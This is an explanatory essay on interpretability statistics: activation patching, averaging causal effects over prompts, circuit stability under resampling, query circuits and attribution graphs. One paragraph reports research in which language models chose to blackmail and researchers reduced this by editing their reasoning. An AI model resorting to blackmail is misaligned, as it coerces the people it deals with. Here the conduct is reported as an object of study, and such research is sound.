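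Unlike Maria's doctor, a developer can go back and retrain the model. For a large model this is usually too expensive, and it also brings back the coupling problem, because training starts from random weights and uses the data in random order. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) stress that even retraining on identical data can produce a different model. They therefore compare the distribution of models with and without a training example, much as Bogdan and colleagues compare distributions of answers. In a small regression task, removing one data point shifted the average prediction the most. Removing another shifted the average only modestly but made the predictions vary much more from run to run. Comparing only averages would have missed this increase.

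Lesci and colleagues object that averaging over training runs measures how much an architecture memorises, when people often want to know about a specific model. *MAGIC* (2025) fixes all the randomness and estimates how such a model would have behaved if the data had been different. It does so by differentiating through the entire training process, which for one test image takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. The exact calculation needs a separate pass back through training for each prediction, so *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) tries to share the computation across many predictions.

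The estimates also get worse over long training runs. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) compared them with the results of retraining. For a full run of an 86-million-parameter model, the correlation was only 0.17 to 0.22, even after the researchers fixed a numerical overflow. For 100-step stretches of training in a 152-million-parameter model, it was 0.86 to 0.99. So researchers can predict how different data would affect a short stretch of training, but this doesn't give them the counterfactual model at the end of a full run. *GUDA* (2026), which studies image generators, uses "counterfactual" to mean a comparison of models with and without a group of training images, and explicitly not a unit-level causal counterfactual.

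### States the network doesn't normally reach

Even when researchers can compute a patched run exactly, the patch can put the network into a state that no ordinary input would produce, and the network may then respond through parts it doesn't normally use. In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) build a network small enough to check by hand.

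The network takes four numbers, h₁ to h₄, and passes them to three units. Each unit computes a weighted sum and outputs it if it's positive, or zero otherwise (a function called ReLU):

- Unit 1: 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5
- Unit 2: h₂ − 0.5
- Unit 3: h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄

The score is the sum of the three outputs. The network's answer is A if the score is positive and B otherwise. Natural inputs produce only four vectors, two for each class.

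To find out what separates the classes, a researcher averages the two A vectors, averages the two B vectors and subtracts. The result is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to a B vector should turn the B into an A, and it does:

| Vector | Values | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A, case 1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Natural A, case 2 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
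| Natural B, case 1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Natural B, case 2 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Patched B, case 1 | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Patched B, case 2 | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

In the first patched case, the answer changes only because unit 3 becomes active, and unit 3 is inactive on all four natural vectors. In the second, the answer changes because of unit 1, which the network does use for one of the natural A vectors. The patched vectors and the natural A vectors have the same average score, 0.375, so the patch looks like a perfect success and the average does not show the difference between the two cases.

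The averaging is part of the cause, because the mean of the two A vectors, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), has a score of zero, so the network would classify it as a B. When Grant and colleagues moved the patched vectors to the nearest point between the two natural A vectors, which is this mean, the answer no longer changed to A.

A hidden route can also change the network's answer later, in contexts the researcher didn't test. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a third answer, C, which normally wins only when a separate context value is at least 1. After the first patch, C wins whenever the value exceeds 0.75. A researcher who tested the patch only at low context values would see the expected A every time.

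Patching between two single prompts involves no averaging, but it can still produce a state that the model never reaches naturally. Suppose a layer's natural states fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. If a researcher takes the first coordinate from the state (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1), the patched state is (1, 1), which combines two natural coordinates but lies outside the disc, about 1.41 from the origin. Grant and colleagues also measured three common intervention methods on real models, and in each the patched states differed from natural states more than natural states differ from one another.

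How much this matters depends on the claim. If a patched state has strayed in a direction that doesn't affect later layers, the deviation doesn't change the output, so it doesn't matter for claims about the output alone. Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far patched states stray in directions that do affect later layers, and testing each patch in several contexts.

Edited text has the same weakness. Macar and colleagues tried to stop models from blackmailing by inserting sentences into their reasoning. Handwritten sentences and sentences taken from other traces barely changed the blackmail rate. Sentences with the same kind of message that the model had produced itself at that point had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated the blackmail. A researcher who had tried only handwritten sentences might have concluded that the model's written reasoning had little influence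 on its actions.

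## The case for the average over a task's prompts

Researchers who want to know how a model does a task usually average each component's NIE over many of the task's prompts, because they assume that a mechanism recurs across them. The attention head in the Anna and Peter example had an NIE of −2.0, but part of that may have come from those two names, or from the park and the ball. If the researcher averages the NIE over a few hundred versions of the prompt with other names and places, the effects of particular words largely cancel out. The mean then measures how much the head contributes to finding the right name in general.

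Mueller and colleagues define a mechanism as a causal chain from a cause to an effect, and they want researchers to find causal graphs that explain how a model will generalise. A chain traced on one prompt can't do that on its own. As Wu and colleagues recount, early work often looked at single prompts, which gave little insight into how models handle a whole task, so researchers switched to averages. (Wu and colleagues themselves doubt that one circuit serves a whole task, because different templates activated different circuits in their experiments.)

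*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) offers some support for the idea that the recurring part is what matters. The researchers had five Pythia models copy sequences of tokens, varying only how common the tokens were in the training data. The 75 circuits they extracted differed in their edges, but in every model above 70 million parameters, a core shared across most frequency bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. A researcher with only one of these circuits couldn't have identified which part of it was the core.

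Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) reported an early average of this kind in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They ran GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) on 1,000 factual prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", where the right answer is "Seattle". They added random noise to the vectors for the subject (here, the Space Needle) instead of writing counterfactual prompts. They then measured the indirect effect by denoising, which meant restoring one clean hidden state at a time and recording how far the probability of the right answer recovered.

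In Meng and colleagues' experiment, noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the state at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, the average indirect effect peaked at 6.6 points for MLPs and only 1.6 for attention, so they proposed that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about the subject. No single prompt could have supported such a general claim, and some prompts don't fit it. When the model recalled where Mitsubishi Electric has its headquarters, the decisive state was at "Mitsubishi" rather than at the last subject token, "Electric".

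This kind of average favours a component that works in the same place every time. Restoring a run of ten MLP outputs around layer 17 raised the probability of the right answer to 15.0% on average, while picking the best run separately for each fact raised it to 23.6%. Some of that gap is inevitable because the best of many options beats a fixed one, but the best location may also vary from fact to fact.

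### From single effects to a circuit

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard set out the logic of averaging in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*. They write S(e, x, x′) for the NIE of an edge e on one prompt pair. The target is the mean of this score over D, the joint distribution of clean and counterfactual prompts:

μₑ = E[S(e, x, x′)] for pairs (x, x′) from D

Researchers can't usually run every pair in D, so they estimate μₑ by Ŝ(e), the mean over a sample. A selection rule A then turns the estimates for all the edges into a circuit:

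C = A({Ŝ(e)}, Λ)

Here Λ stands for settings such as the number of edges to keep. A typical rule keeps the edges with the largest absolute scores, then prunes any that have no path to the output.

Once D is fixed, μₑ is a fact about the network, just as the effect on one pair is. The circuit also depends on the sample and the selection rule, so two researchers studying the same network and distribution can find different circuits.

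They will probably also approximate the scores to save time. Edge attribution patching (EAP) multiplies the change in an edge's activation by the gradient, which measures how sensitive the outcome is to that activation. EAP-IG averages the gradient over several steps between the two prompts.

### The prompts at hand and the prompts behind them

Suppose a researcher patches a head on 100 prompt pairs and finds a mean NIE of −1.6. This is the exact mean for those 100 pairs, so a standard error would be meaningless. If the researcher instead uses it to estimate the mean over all pairs that the same program could have generated, its standard error is s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the unit-level effects and n is the number of pairs patched.

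Researchers sometimes limit their claims to the cases they tested. In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) compared patching one component with patching two at once in 185 runs across three models. In 171 of the runs, the two-component patches exposed a certain interaction more than ten times as strongly as the single-component patches did. Because the runs shared prompts and tasks, Kadu and colleagues report this as a count and make no claim about a wider population.

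The two targets can also be the same. If a generator for the greater-than task uses 120 nouns and start years ending in 02 to 98 within one century, it can produce 11,640 prompts. A researcher could run them all and have no sampling error for that generator, but the result would still cover only one sentence frame.

When researchers do have to sample, they need far fewer units than a trial does. Suppose the unit-level effects have a standard deviation of 1 and the outcomes have a standard deviation of 3. With paired runs on 100 units, the standard error of the average effect is 1/√100 = 0.1. A trial would have to split the 100 units into two arms of 50, which gives a standard error of √(3²/50 + 3²/50) = 0.6. It would need 3,600 patients to reach 0.1. The trial's error is larger because it includes all the differences between patients, even those unrelated to the drug.

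In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) recommends the same kind of pairing for comparing two language models on one test. Miller treats the test's questions as a random draw from an unseen "super-population". The variance of the average score then has two parts, one from the choice of questions and one from the random sampling of the model's answers. If researchers score the model's next-token probabilities instead of sampled answers, the second part disappears, as it does for an NIE based on logit differences.

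Researchers rarely fix the number of tests in advance and look at the result only once. They check the average as results come in, stop when it looks clear, or search for prompts on which the patch fails. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, adapts the statistics to these habits. If each score lies between 0 and 1, a standard bound guarantees with 95% confidence that the mean of 738 independent tests is within 0.05 of the true mean, but only if the researcher chose that number in advance. Asiaee instead uses a confidence interval that stays valid however often the researcher checks it. The simplest version needs many more tests, but a version that adapts to the observed variance reduced the number by a factor of 10 to 30 in Asiaee's experiments.

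### Prompts that share a template

The formula s/√n assumes that the units are independent. Prompts from one template usually aren't, because they share their wording, length and name positions, and a head may respond to any of these. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this dependence as the share of the variance in unit-level effects that lies between templates.

With m prompts per template, the variance of the average is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what the simple formula gives. For 1,000 prompts from 10 templates, with ρ = 0.3, the factor is 1 + 99 × 0.3 = 30.7, so the prompts carry as much information as about 33 independent ones. Generating more prompts from the same templates hardly helps, since the equivalent number cannot exceed 10/0.3, or about 33.3. Using 100 templates with 10 prompts each would raise it to about 270.

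How much this matters depends on what the claim covers. If s = 1, the same 1,000 prompts give three different standard errors:

| The average is meant to describe | What could have been different | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| These 1,000 prompts | nothing | 0 |
| All prompts from these 10 templates | the words in the templates | 0.026 |
| All prompts from templates like these | the templates and the words | 0.175 |

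The simple formula gives 0.032, which slightly overstates the uncertainty for the second claim and greatly understates it for the third. In a paper, the statement "the model uses this head for IOI" is something like the third claim.

Miller gives examples from language model tests. One reading test, DROP, asks many questions about each passage, and Miller found a standard error of 0.44 when treating the questions as independent but 1.34 after allowing for the shared passages. In a maths test that repeats each question in several languages, the same kind of correction raised the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 percentage points. *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) applies the correction to templates, using 889 items from 25 templates to test several generations of a small model. With the correction, the gain in the third generation was clearly above zero in only one of four training runs.

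The correction still assumes that the templates are a random sample from a larger population. In practice, researchers write a dozen or so templates that they expect to work. The 0.175 would be right if these were typical of all the templates for the task, but the data cannot confirm that.

### How much the averaged circuits vary

Méloux and colleagues measured how stable these averages are. They computed exact scores for every edge of GPT-2 small on each input. The standard deviation of an edge's scores across inputs was often close to half their mean, a coefficient of variation of about 0.5. With EAP, which approximates the scores using gradients, the coefficient often exceeded 1.

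Their paper is inconsistent about which task the exact scores are for. The main text says IOI, but the caption of the accompanying figure says greater-than. A second figure in the appendix covers IOI, and the limitations section mentions both tasks. The headline figure therefore probably describes greater-than, with IOI as a second case.

Méloux and colleagues conclude that an edge's effect is "a volatile random variable rather than a fixed property". That is true of the effect on a single prompt pair, but a coefficient of variation of 0.5 isn't a serious problem for estimating the mean. With 100 independent prompts, the standard error would be 5% of the mean, and with the equivalent of 33 it would be about 9%. A coefficient of 1 doubles those figures. However, EAP's scores tended to be smaller than the exact effects, and averaging over more prompts wouldn't correct that systematic error.

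The selection of edges is more sensitive to sampling error than the mean is. Suppose two edges are candidates for the last place in a circuit, and their true means are 0.051 and 0.049. With 100 independent prompts, a coefficient of variation of 0.5 and unrelated errors, the weaker edge ranks higher 29% of the time. With a coefficient of 1, it ranks higher 39% of the time. Small errors in the estimated means can therefore put the wrong edge in the circuit.

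To see how much circuits changed, Méloux and colleagues ran EAP-IG on the three standard tasks in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B, a newer small model from Meta. They varied the prompts by drawing from the original dataset with replacement to make 100 bootstrap datasets, by generating new datasets, and by paraphrasing the prompts. Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model disagree.

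| Change to the prompts | Jaccard index, as reported | Jaccard index, without subject-verb agreement | Circuit error, as reported | Circuit error, without subject-verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | 0.561 | 0.43 | 0.440 | 0.38 |
| New datasets | 0.790 | 0.75 | 0.300 | 0.16 |
| Paraphrases | 0.799 | 0.80 | 0.150 | 0.15 |

The reported averages aren't quite comparable, because Méloux and colleagues didn't paraphrase the subject-verb agreement prompts. Averaging only their results for the other two tasks makes the bootstrap look worse and removes nearly all of the difference in error between new datasets and paraphrases.

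They read the table as evidence that the specific edges vary with the sample, while the general mechanism is more robust to rewording. But the bootstrap is meant to imitate drawing new datasets, so the first two rows should roughly agree if the datasets were the same size. The original data may have been unusual. Circuits in the instruction-tuned Llama model already had an error of about 0.69 on the original IOI prompts, the same as their average under the bootstrap, so resampling can't explain the bootstrap circuits' high error there.

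The circuits were also small, so a difference of one edge changes the Jaccard index considerably. Two seven-edge circuits that share six edges have an index of only 0.75. GPT-2 small scored 1.00 on subject-verb agreement, but its circuit for that task was a single edge under most settings.

Some of the instability comes from the scoring method and can be reduced. Wu and colleagues point out that EAP-IG multiplies an activation's total change by the average gradient, as if the activation changed at a steady rate between the two prompts. Suppose it changes by 0.1 while the gradient is 5, then by 0.9 while the gradient is 1. EAP-IG scores the edge as 1 × 3 = 3. Their method, CEAP, multiplies each change by the gradient at that step and adds the results, giving 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4, which is what the activation contributed along the way. They drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 and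 found that CEAP's circuits overlapped across samples at least as much as EAP-IG's, and often more.

The results also depend on the counterfactual. Méloux and colleagues made counterfactuals for GPT-2 small by adding noise to the token vectors, as Meng and colleagues had done. As the noise amplitude rose from 0.01 to 5, the selected edges changed, and the overlap between circuits was most erratic at about 0.2. This is less surprising if the counterfactual is part of D, because each amplitude then defines a different target. Meng and colleagues had found that reducing their noise to a third of its strength made the total effects too small to show which states mattered.

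Even so, the circuits weren't arbitrary. Méloux and colleagues made 330 circuits for the greater-than task in GPT-2 small while varying many settings at once, including how they combined scores across prompts. Only 464 of the 32,491 edges appeared in any circuit, and the most common edge appeared in 91.5% of them. This fits a stable core of edges plus others that change with the settings, a possibility the researchers also raise.

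They advise anyone who publishes a circuit to repeat the search on at least 100 bootstrap samples and report the average Jaccard index and how much the circuit error varies. They tentatively suggest that the index should be above 0.8. Of the eight combinations of model and task in their own bootstrap tables, only GPT-2 small on subject-verb agreement is stable by that standard. They also recommend justifying the settings, testing others, and showing how the circuit changes with the strength of the counterfactual. Researchers could also publish each edge's mean with an interval, so that readers can see which edges were only narrowly included.

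### Weights that the researcher chooses

Critics of averaging can object that a task doesn't come with a distribution, so the researcher has to invent one. Suppose a head has an average effect of 2.0 on one template and 0.5 on another. If 80% of the prompts come from the first template, the average is 0.8 × 2.0 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 1.7. With an even mix, it's 1.25. Both are correct averages over different distributions, so collecting more data won't settle which to use.

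The mix can also change which head looks more important. If a second head has effects of 1.0 and 1.6 on the two templates, its average is 1.12 in the 80/20 mix and 1.3 in the even one. The two heads swap ranks between the mixes, so a rule that keeps only the top head would give a different circuit for each.

Prompt selection can weight an average implicitly. Meng and colleagues used only facts that GPT-2 XL already completed correctly, so their average describes known facts. The choice of counterfactual prompts can also affect the result. *CircuitSteer* (2026) built circuits in Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google, by contrasting toxic prompts with harmless ones. Redrawing the harmless prompts from the same source gave a circuit with a Jaccard index of 0.818 relative to the original. Using unrelated web text instead gave an index of 0.07, although the resulting changes to the model's behaviour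 were similar.

Other changes of prompt set matter less. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) looked for circuits that distinguish living things from objects in four models, first on the prompts each model handled correctly and then on the 3,076 prompts that all four handled correctly. The circuits stayed mostly the same, but this was a weak test because the second set was a subset of each model's first set.

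A defender of averaging can reply that drug trials have the same problem. The average effect of a blood pressure pill depends on how many young and old patients enrol, but doctors still find the average useful. The comparison works best when there is a real population to average over. For example, a developer with a log of users' prompts can weight templates by how often people write them. For IOI, the usual weights are the proportions in which a program generates the sentences.

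Asiaee's answer is to declare the distribution of prompts and interventions as part of the claim. A researcher who changes the distribution is then making a different claim, so the two results don't contradict each other. Declaring the distribution also lets the sample use different weights from the claim. Suppose the declared mix is 80/20, but the researcher runs 500 prompts from each template to learn more about the rare one. Counting each prompt from the common template 1.6 times and each from the rare one 0.4 times brings the average back to 1.7. Asiaee uses the same correction when a researcher deliberately oversamples interventions that seem likely to fail.

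Heimersheim and Nanda accept that patching results give no evidence about prompts outside the distribution tested, and they suggest using different distributions at different stages. Narrow sets of similar prompts are better for finding out what a component does. To confirm a proposed circuit, they recommend a wide set that varies everything the circuit is supposed to respond to.

Applying a result to another distribution requires an assumption about what stays the same. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) treats this as a case of transportability, the part of causal inference that deals with applying findings from one population to another. If a paper reports 2.0 and 0.5 separately, a reader can calculate that the average for a 30/70 mix is 0.95, assuming that the effects within each template hold. This can't be calculated from the 1.7 alone, and neither the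 separate effects nor the average helps with a template that nobody has run.

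## The case for explaining one prompt at a time

Suppose a doctor tells a language model about a 35-year-old man with sarcoidosis whose legs hurt when he puts weight on them, and the model picks one diagnosis from a list of four. The doctor may want to know whether the model relied on the symptoms or on something irrelevant. An average over a thousand medical questions shows which components usually matter, but the model may have handled this case differently. *Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2026) uses this example as an illustration and argues that circuits for a whole task don't explain why a model gave a particular answer to a particular user.

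A researcher who studies a network doesn't have to rely on an average, as Maria's doctor does. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) adds that averaging an edge's scores over a dataset assumes that the network performs the same computation on every example, and that the usual procedure never tests this. Researchers who study one prompt don't need that assumption, but they do have to show that the circuit they find explains the network's answer.

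### Query circuits

A query circuit is a small set of edges that accounts for a model's answer to one prompt. To find one, Wu and Barez write a counterfactual prompt. For a multiple-choice question, they keep the four options but replace the question with "Which is the most possible answer?" They estimate every edge's NIE on the pair of prompts with EAP-IG and keep the N edges with the highest scores. Then they run the model with all the other edges set to their counterfactual values.

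The counterfactual still determines what the circuit explains. Wu and Barez's counterfactual picks out edges that connect the question to the options. An earlier benchmark changed the option labels from letters to numbers, which Wu and Barez say mostly picks out edges that match labels.

The usual faithfulness score, (m − b′) / (b − b′), is often unreliable on a single question because its denominator can be near zero or negative. The full model's score on the real question (b) may be close to or below its score with the question removed (b′), because models tend to favour certain option positions. Wu and Barez give three examples from a marketing exam, using Llama 3.2 1B. The outcome is the probability of the right option minus the average probability of the three wrong ones.

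| Question | Edges in the circuit | Full model (b) | Question removed (b′) | Circuit (m) | Usual score | NDF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | −0.04 | −0.16 | 0.10 | 2.15 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 250,000 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 1.32 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 5,000 | 0.96 | 0.53 | −0.13 | −1.57 | 0.00 |

On the first question, the circuit favours the right answer but the full model doesn't, so the circuit explains the model's behaviour poorly. It scores 2.15 because b and b′ differ by only 0.12. On the second, the model does better without the question than with it.

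Wu and Barez's replacement is Normalized Deviation Faithfulness (NDF), which measures how far the circuit is from the full model in either direction:

NDF = 1 − min(|(b − m) / (b − b′)|, 1)

A circuit scores 1 if it matches the model and 0 if it misses by at least the gap between the two prompts. In the Anna and Peter example, b was 3.2 and b′ was −2.8, so circuits with logit differences of 2.6 and 3.8 would both get 0.9. The usual score would give the second circuit 1.1.

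NDF is always between 0 and 1, but it still depends on the gap. The first circuit misses by 0.14 and scores 0. The same miss on the third question, where the gap is 0.43, would have scored about 0.67.

The usual score also fluctuates as the circuit grows. In Wu and Barez's examples, it often rose above 1 or fell below 0 as they added edges, and averaging over 152 astronomy questions didn't remove the fluctuation. A critic could conclude that a single prompt has no stable circuit to find. NDF gives steadier curves, though partly because its cut-off turns both 2.15 and −1.57 into 0. Some of the fluctuation is probably real, because what an edge contributes depends on which other edges are present. A circuit can get worse when it gains an edge that carries a signal for the wrong answer, then improve when it gains one that cancels that signal.

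### Searching through paraphrases

Ranking edges on one prompt worked badly. For IOI in GPT-2 small, 1,000-edge circuits found on single prompts recovered less than half of the model's performance on average, while one circuit of the same size built from average scores recovered about 65% of performance on the dataset. On the astronomy questions, single-prompt circuits needed about 100,000 edges, a quarter of the model's edges, to beat edges picked at random.

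Wu and Barez blame noisy gradients and scoring edges one at a time, which ignores how edges combine. An irrelevant edge can score high on one prompt by chance, and averaging over many prompts reduces the effect of such errors.

They noticed that when the circuit found on a prompt failed, circuits found on paraphrases of that prompt sometimes worked. Their method, Best-of-N sampling, uses this. They write nine paraphrases and score the edges separately on the original and on each paraphrase, which gives ten circuits. They then test all ten on the original prompt and keep the one with the highest NDF.

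Across nine subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark, Best-of-N reached an average NDF of about 0.6 with 5,000 of Llama 3.2 1B's 386,713 edges (1.3%). The single-prompt ranking, which uses only the original question, took about 200,000 edges to reach the same level. In Llama 3 8B, Best-of-N reached 0.4 with 5,000 edges (0.3%), while the single-prompt ranking didn't reach 0.4 even with 300,000. Best-of-N also did better on 1,000 IOI prompts, 1,172 science questions from ARC Challenge, and 500 additions and 500 multiplications with up to five numbers, such as 41+260+303+48+87.

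Taking the best of ten circuits raises the score even if all ten are bad, so the 0.6 should be compared with the scores of random circuits. On MMLU and ARC, randomly chosen circuits get about 0.1 to 0.2. When Wu and Barez took the best of ten random circuits on the astronomy questions, the score stayed near 0.2 until the circuits had more than 50,000 edges, so selection alone doesn't explain the result.

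Wu and Barez tested whether the paraphrases help through averaging. They averaged each edge's score over the original prompt and its paraphrases, and the resulting circuits were no better than those from the original alone. They suspect that averaging lowers the scores of edges that matter only for the original. The paraphrases seem to help mainly by perturbing the ranking of edges. Adding random noise to the original scores, or swapping some edges at random, also produced small faithful circuits on the astronomy questions, though paraphrases worked better.

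Still, the method does use other prompts. For IOI, the nine "paraphrases" are other prompts from the dataset with different words, so they help only if the model handles them much as it handles the original. For one IOI prompt, Wu and Barez compared seven 500-edge circuits: one from the prompt itself, five from its paraphrases and one from average scores over 1,000 prompts. All seven shared 66 edges, whereas even two random circuits of that size would share only about eight. Another 23 edges appeared in every circuit except the one from the original prompt, so a researcher who had looked only at that prompt would have missed them.

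A high NDF also doesn't show that a circuit is the only explanation, because the score is based on one number from one prompt, and circuits with quite different edges can reproduce that number. Wu and Barez ran the reverse test as well, removing each circuit and keeping the rest of the model. The remainder scored badly, as expected if the circuit is necessary. But it also scored badly when they removed the less faithful circuits found by other methods, so this test can't identify the right circuit.

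### Attribution graphs

The nodes in a query circuit are attention heads and MLPs, which are hard to interpret on their own. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic trace single prompts through units that are easier to interpret. They first train a substitute for the model's MLPs, called a cross-layer transcoder, which is made up of features. Many of these features respond to a recognisable concept such as Texas. Their largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, the company's small commercial model from 2024, has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on a typical token.

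In a smaller research model, the best version of the substitute predicted the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt. It reuses the attention patterns from the original run and adds a correction wherever the features fail to reproduce an MLP's output, so its output on that prompt matches the original model's exactly.

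Fixing the attention patterns also makes the features' direct effects on each other linear. The edge from one feature to another is

A = a × w,

where a is the first feature's activation on this prompt and w is the strength of the connection, which depends partly on the fixed attention patterns. If a "Texas" feature has an activation of 4 and a connection of 0.5 to a "say Austin" feature, it contributes 2. On a prompt where the Texas feature is inactive, it contributes nothing. The method needs no counterfactual prompt, because each edge in effect compares a feature's activation with zero, the usual value for a sparse feature.

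The resulting network of features and edges is called an attribution graph. The researchers prune it, which typically removes nine in ten features and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained. They also group related features by hand. Because the local replacement model may work differently from the original, they treat the graph as a hypothesis and test it by changing features in the original model.

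Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer to "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". One path ran from Dallas to Texas to Austin, and another ran straight from Dallas to Austin. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features and led the model to name other state capitals. Replacing the Texas features with California features from a prompt about Oakland made the model answer "Sacramento".

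The method does worse on the doctor's kind of question. Ameisen and colleagues asked a model what year the Second World War ended and gave it three options. The graph showed that the model answered "B" because a feature was active just after that option, but not how the model identified 1945 as the right answer. That part of the computation happened in the attention patterns, which the method takes as given. Query circuits include the attention heads, so each method partly covers what the other misses.

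### From one graph to a general claim

Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic are cautious about what they conclude from a single graph. They say the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They call their published cases "existence proofs" that a mechanism operates in certain contexts, and acknowledge that these cases are a biased sample. In one case, the model had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active before it began the second line, so it seems to have planned the rhyme. They found such features in about half of the poems they looked at. In the other half, the model may not have planned, or the transcoder may have had no feature for the planned word.

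Comparing graphs can reveal a shared mechanism but can also miss one. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all twelve. The transcoder had split what looks like one function into many narrower features. For this reason, Lindsey and colleagues call the generalisation they observe a lower bound.

Ameisen and colleagues ultimately want a graph whose units and connections hold on every prompt, but they say theirs is valid only locally. To get closer, they read connections from the transcoder's own weights, which don't change between prompts. Many of the strongest connections made no sense because they linked features that are never active together. One way to filter these out is to multiply each weight by the first feature's average activation over many prompts, counting that activation as zero wherever the second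 feature is inactive. A weight of 5 then becomes 0 if the two features are never active together, and a weight of 0.4 becomes 1.2 if the average is 3.

The researchers compare this to averaging many attribution graphs, so they are still averaging when they want to make a general claim. Narrowing the domain also helped, and most of the connections made sense when they kept only the features that were active on at least 10 of 10,000 addition problems.

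In 2026, several groups worked on producing these explanations in bulk. Franco and Rohr (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, extract a circuit from a single forward pass and find that the circuits for different prompts form clusters. *ADAG* (2026) traces circuits through a model's own MLP neurons, then groups and describes the neurons automatically. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, have a language model label and group a graph's features, which can take a person one or two hours. Using the model costs about five cents per heavily pruned graph.

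Patel and colleagues tested their system on 100 questions like the one about Dallas, using Gemma-2-2B. It found a group of features for the intermediate state or country in 97 of them. In two of the other three, the graph contained the features but the system missed them. The count of 97 summarizes many prompts, but it differs from an average effect because the researchers explained each prompt before counting. A prompt with features for Texas and a prompt with different features for California can both count.

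*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) also pools last, finding a circuit for each of 1,000 inputs and then using a consensus threshold to combine them into a circuit for the task. The researcher also has to justify the choice of threshold.

Patel and colleagues also used their system to look for surprises. They labelled graphs for 1,000 Wikipedia snippets, had another model pick ten, and judged two of them interesting. One snippet described a highway that "begins to follow the North", and the model predicted "Fork". Features for rivers were active even though the text hadn't mentioned water, and when the researchers let the model continue, it wrote about a fork of the Flathead River. They present this as a way to generate hypotheses, and note that other researchers needed dedicated studies to follow up on the planning result. According to *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe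 Prompting* (2025), one such study counts a word as planned only if it can be predicted from the model's features before the model writes it, and those features affect whether the model writes it.

### Causes that hide each other

A head that matters can have an NIE of 0 if another head has the same function. Suppose patching either of two such heads alone in the Anna and Peter example leaves the logit difference at 3.2, while patching both lowers it to −1.0. The pair has an NIE of −4.2, but a researcher who ranked heads by their individual effects would leave both out of the explanation.

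Mueller compares this to two children who throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. The bottle would have broken with only one of the throws, but it would be odd to say that neither broke it. Philosophers call this overdetermination and distinguish it from preemption, where one cause stops the other from acting, as when the first rock breaks the bottle before the second arrives. Examples of preemption include the backup heads that Wang and colleagues found and the later layers that compensated for lost ones in McGrath and colleagues' experiments.

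Averaging doesn't help if the two heads duplicate each other on every prompt, because the measured effect is zero each time. It can help if they duplicate each other on only some prompts. Mueller imagines one neuron that detects geographical terms and another that detects political ones, both of which lead the model to predict a country's name. They may look interchangeable on a narrow set of questions, but a more varied set, which a single prompt can't provide, would show the difference between them.

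The researcher can vary the intervention on that prompt instead. GPT-2 small is small enough to patch every pair of heads, which takes 10,296 runs. Patching every pair of edges is far less practical because there are about 528 million, and testing pairs would still miss a set of three duplicates. Mueller suggests a greedy search over combinations, and also adding a component's activation where it is normally absent to see whether this alone produces the behaviour.

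Attribution graphs avoid part of the problem. An edge measures what a feature contributes to the next one, not whether the answer would stay the same without it, so two active features that do the same job can both appear. But the graphs normally show only active features, and a backup may be inactive until the main route fails. Ameisen and colleagues ran into a similar difficulty with the features that produce "I can't answer" responses, because these are inactive when the question is about a familiar person. They found these features by comparing a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about an invented Michael Batkin, so they needed a second prompt to explain the first.

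It's unclear how often simultaneous causes hide each other in practice. In 2024, Mueller wrote that nobody had shown this in a large language model. He added that when components have similar effects, those effects usually add up, so each component has some measurable effect. Preemption is better documented, and researchers can look for it by removing the components they have already found and searching again.

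### Choosing where to intervene

An explanation of one answer ought to help someone change that answer, but an early test was discouraging. Meng and colleagues had traced facts to MLPs in the middle layers and edited the facts there. In 2023, Hase and colleagues found that the size of a tracing effect barely predicted where a fact could best be edited. Mueller suggests that this could be partly because the analysis missed some causes. Another possible reason is that tracing shows where the model normally carries a fact, while an edit only has to override it somewhere.

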